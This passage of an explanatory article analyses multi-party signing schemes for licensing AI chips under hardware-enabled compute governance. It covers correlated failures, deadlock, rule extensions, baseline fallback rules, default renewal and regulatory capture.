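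Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires a small group of approvers, all major states or blocs, to agree on every new rule. This protects each approver from the others, but the rules can only be as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Adding approvers also slows decisions, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

### When the parties fail together

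The 0.12% figure holds only if the parties fail independently, which is least likely in a crisis. A war or a cyberattack could put several of them out of reach at once. If they all use the same signing software, one bug could stop them all, as one expired certificate stopped both of SoftBank's centers.

Suppose a shared problem makes all five parties unreachable 1% of the time, in addition to their separate failures. The failure rate when three signatures are required rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. When all five are required, it rises only from 22.6% to 23.4%. Adding more parties would not bring the failure rate below 1% if the shared problem affected them too.

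Several parties can also refuse together. If three of the five governments belong to one alliance and three signatures are enough, the alliance can grant or block any license, so an owner outside the alliance effectively faces a single issuer. A designer should therefore ask how many of the parties would still decide independently in a crisis.

Separate software and distant servers would remove some technical causes of shared failure. For states that do not trust each other's hardware, Aarne and Petrie consider putting two secure processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This protects against a hidden backdoor in either processor but, like a unanimity requirement, it lets a fault in one processor stop the chip.

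### Extending old rules during a disagreement

If every approver must sign new rules and they cannot agree, the old rules eventually expire and all the chips lock down. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers, or even a single one, keep the old rules in force by extending the lifetime of the current firmware. New rules would still need every approver.

The size of this smaller group involves the same trade-off. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, two of them can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. If one signature is enough, nobody can block an extension this way. But an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules exist.

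Other states could ask for proof of which version the chips are running, but a government could claim to have lost some of them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in its own secure processor, which would number everything it signs and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

They also consider keeping the veto, so that AI development continues only with the consent of every major party. People who think AI could threaten humanity's survival may find that reasonable. The veto would be easier to accept if it stopped only the research and development of new models and let chips keep running existing ones.

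### Falling back to baseline rules

A baseline ruleset could provide that separation. When a chip's license or firmware expires, the chip continues certain kinds of work at full speed and blocks everything else. The overview compares the baseline to a bill of rights, because neither the issuer nor the rule makers can take the permitted uses away.

The baseline could allow any work on a small enough cluster, which would protect a university group or a small company. The chips would have to confirm that few of them are linked together and that their connection to the outside is slow. If the limit were 64 chips, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than 12 years at the speed assumed for the example cluster.

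It could also allow particular workloads at any scale once the authorities have signed them as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or a specific language model running with its safeguards on. A hospital that uses an approved model could then keep using it even without a valid license. The overview points out that if the authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that serve users could run without a license. Owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models.

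The example cluster would gain almost nothing from the fallback, because its training job is too large for the first kind of permission and probably too new for the second. In event A, the three-day outage, it would lose as much as if its chips halted, though the designers should at least let it save its work first. A same-sized cluster serving an approved model would lose nothing, so an issuer would have little leverage over it by refusing to renew its license.

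In event B, thieves with 1,000 stolen chips could run approved models on all of them, or split them into 16 small clusters and run anything on them. This would allow as many chip-days of unlicensed work as the logging-only option. That may be acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs, but it would not suit export controls, because the chips would still be well worth smuggling.

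Thieves might also try to link the small clusters over the internet. Ansari cites research in which startups trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. The limit on outside connections therefore matters as much as the limit on cluster size.

The baseline's permanence protects owners, but it also makes mistakes permanent. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could reliably repair a security hole in the baseline without the owners' cooperation. Nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous, either. The technical report describes a simpler fallback, a throttled mode that nobody can revoke, but its speed is hard to choose. The chip must be slow enough for the rules to remain effective but fast enough to be more useful than a halted one.

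Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rules to be too difficult for early flexHEG devices, though later ones might include them. The fallback could make majority voting more acceptable, since an outvoted state would keep some use of its chips. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Making refusal harder than renewal

The extension scheme makes it easier to keep old rules than to adopt new ones, and a license system could similarly make it easier to renew a license than to get a first one. An owner's first license might need signatures from four of five parties, and each routine renewal only two. Any two reachable parties could then keep an existing cluster running, and stopping it would take four refusals. Stolen chips would also qualify for the easier renewal, so the parties would need to share reports of theft quickly.

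The chip cannot count votes against renewal, because its owner would never deliver them. If r refusals should be enough to block renewal, the designer has to make the chip require k = n − r + 1 signatures from the n parties. But the parties could also vote on refusal among themselves before anything is sent to the chip. Petrie and Aarne hint at this when they suggest that "lack of update" might itself need approval from k of n parties.

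Renewal could also be the default. Each party's server would sign every routine request automatically unless, say, three of the five parties had voted to refuse. An ill or undecided official would no longer hold up a renewal, and a government that wanted to block an owner's renewal would have to persuade two others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for similar automatic approval in normal times.

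Renewal by default would not help if the servers were down. A government could also block renewal by switching off its own server, since the chip still counts only signatures. Any delay in voting would benefit thieves, because stolen chips that came due for renewal before the vote finished could run for another week.

The parties could also agree to publish a reason for every refusal, such as a reported theft or a particular broken rule. The owner could then challenge that reason in court, and other owners could see whether the issuer treated similar cases alike. Some reasons would rest on secret intelligence, which a government might show only to the other key holders.

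A related proposal in the overview is that authorities should be able to prove which licenses they have and have not issued. They can prove that they issued a license by showing the signed copy. Proving that they never signed one is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

### Capture, deadlock and the missing prototype

Sharing control does not guarantee fair rules. Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture the regulators and that authoritarian governments could abuse control over computing. Several governments that listen to the same companies may well agree on a rule that shuts out competitors. Aarne and Petrie consider banning future rules that disadvantage particular states, but find it hard to define such a ban precisely enough for a device to enforce.

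A "ratchet" that only lets rules become looser would be easier to build. Owners would not have to fear new restrictions, but nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared. The first rules would therefore have to be very strict.

Deadlock creates the opposite problem if extensions are easy, because outdated rules can then stay in force for years. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for two years of deadlock, a cap set at the size of today's largest training run would end up allowing only a sixteenth of the computing developers wanted to use. Meanwhile, better algorithms could make models trained under the cap more dangerous than the people who set it expected.

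A state could also exploit deadlock to cheat. If it found a security hole in the firmware, it could use the hole to remove the restrictions on its own chips and then veto the repair, which would leave it as the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make an agreement on shared rules unacceptable to many important states.

Practical experience is also limited. In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and graded the idea "speculative". Checking the signatures is easy, since Petrie and Aarne's program for it fits on a page. Ansari's open questions include who should hold the keys, how to protect them, how much delay the approvals would add, and what to do when one party does not respond. The chip also has to enforce the result, and nobody has yet built hardware such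 as Petrie's license circuits.

Researchers could study some of these questions before that hardware exists. For example, five organizations in different countries could sign test licenses every week on ordinary servers and record how often at least three of them responded in time. This would replace the assumed 5% with a measurement, but it would not show how governments behave in a crisis.
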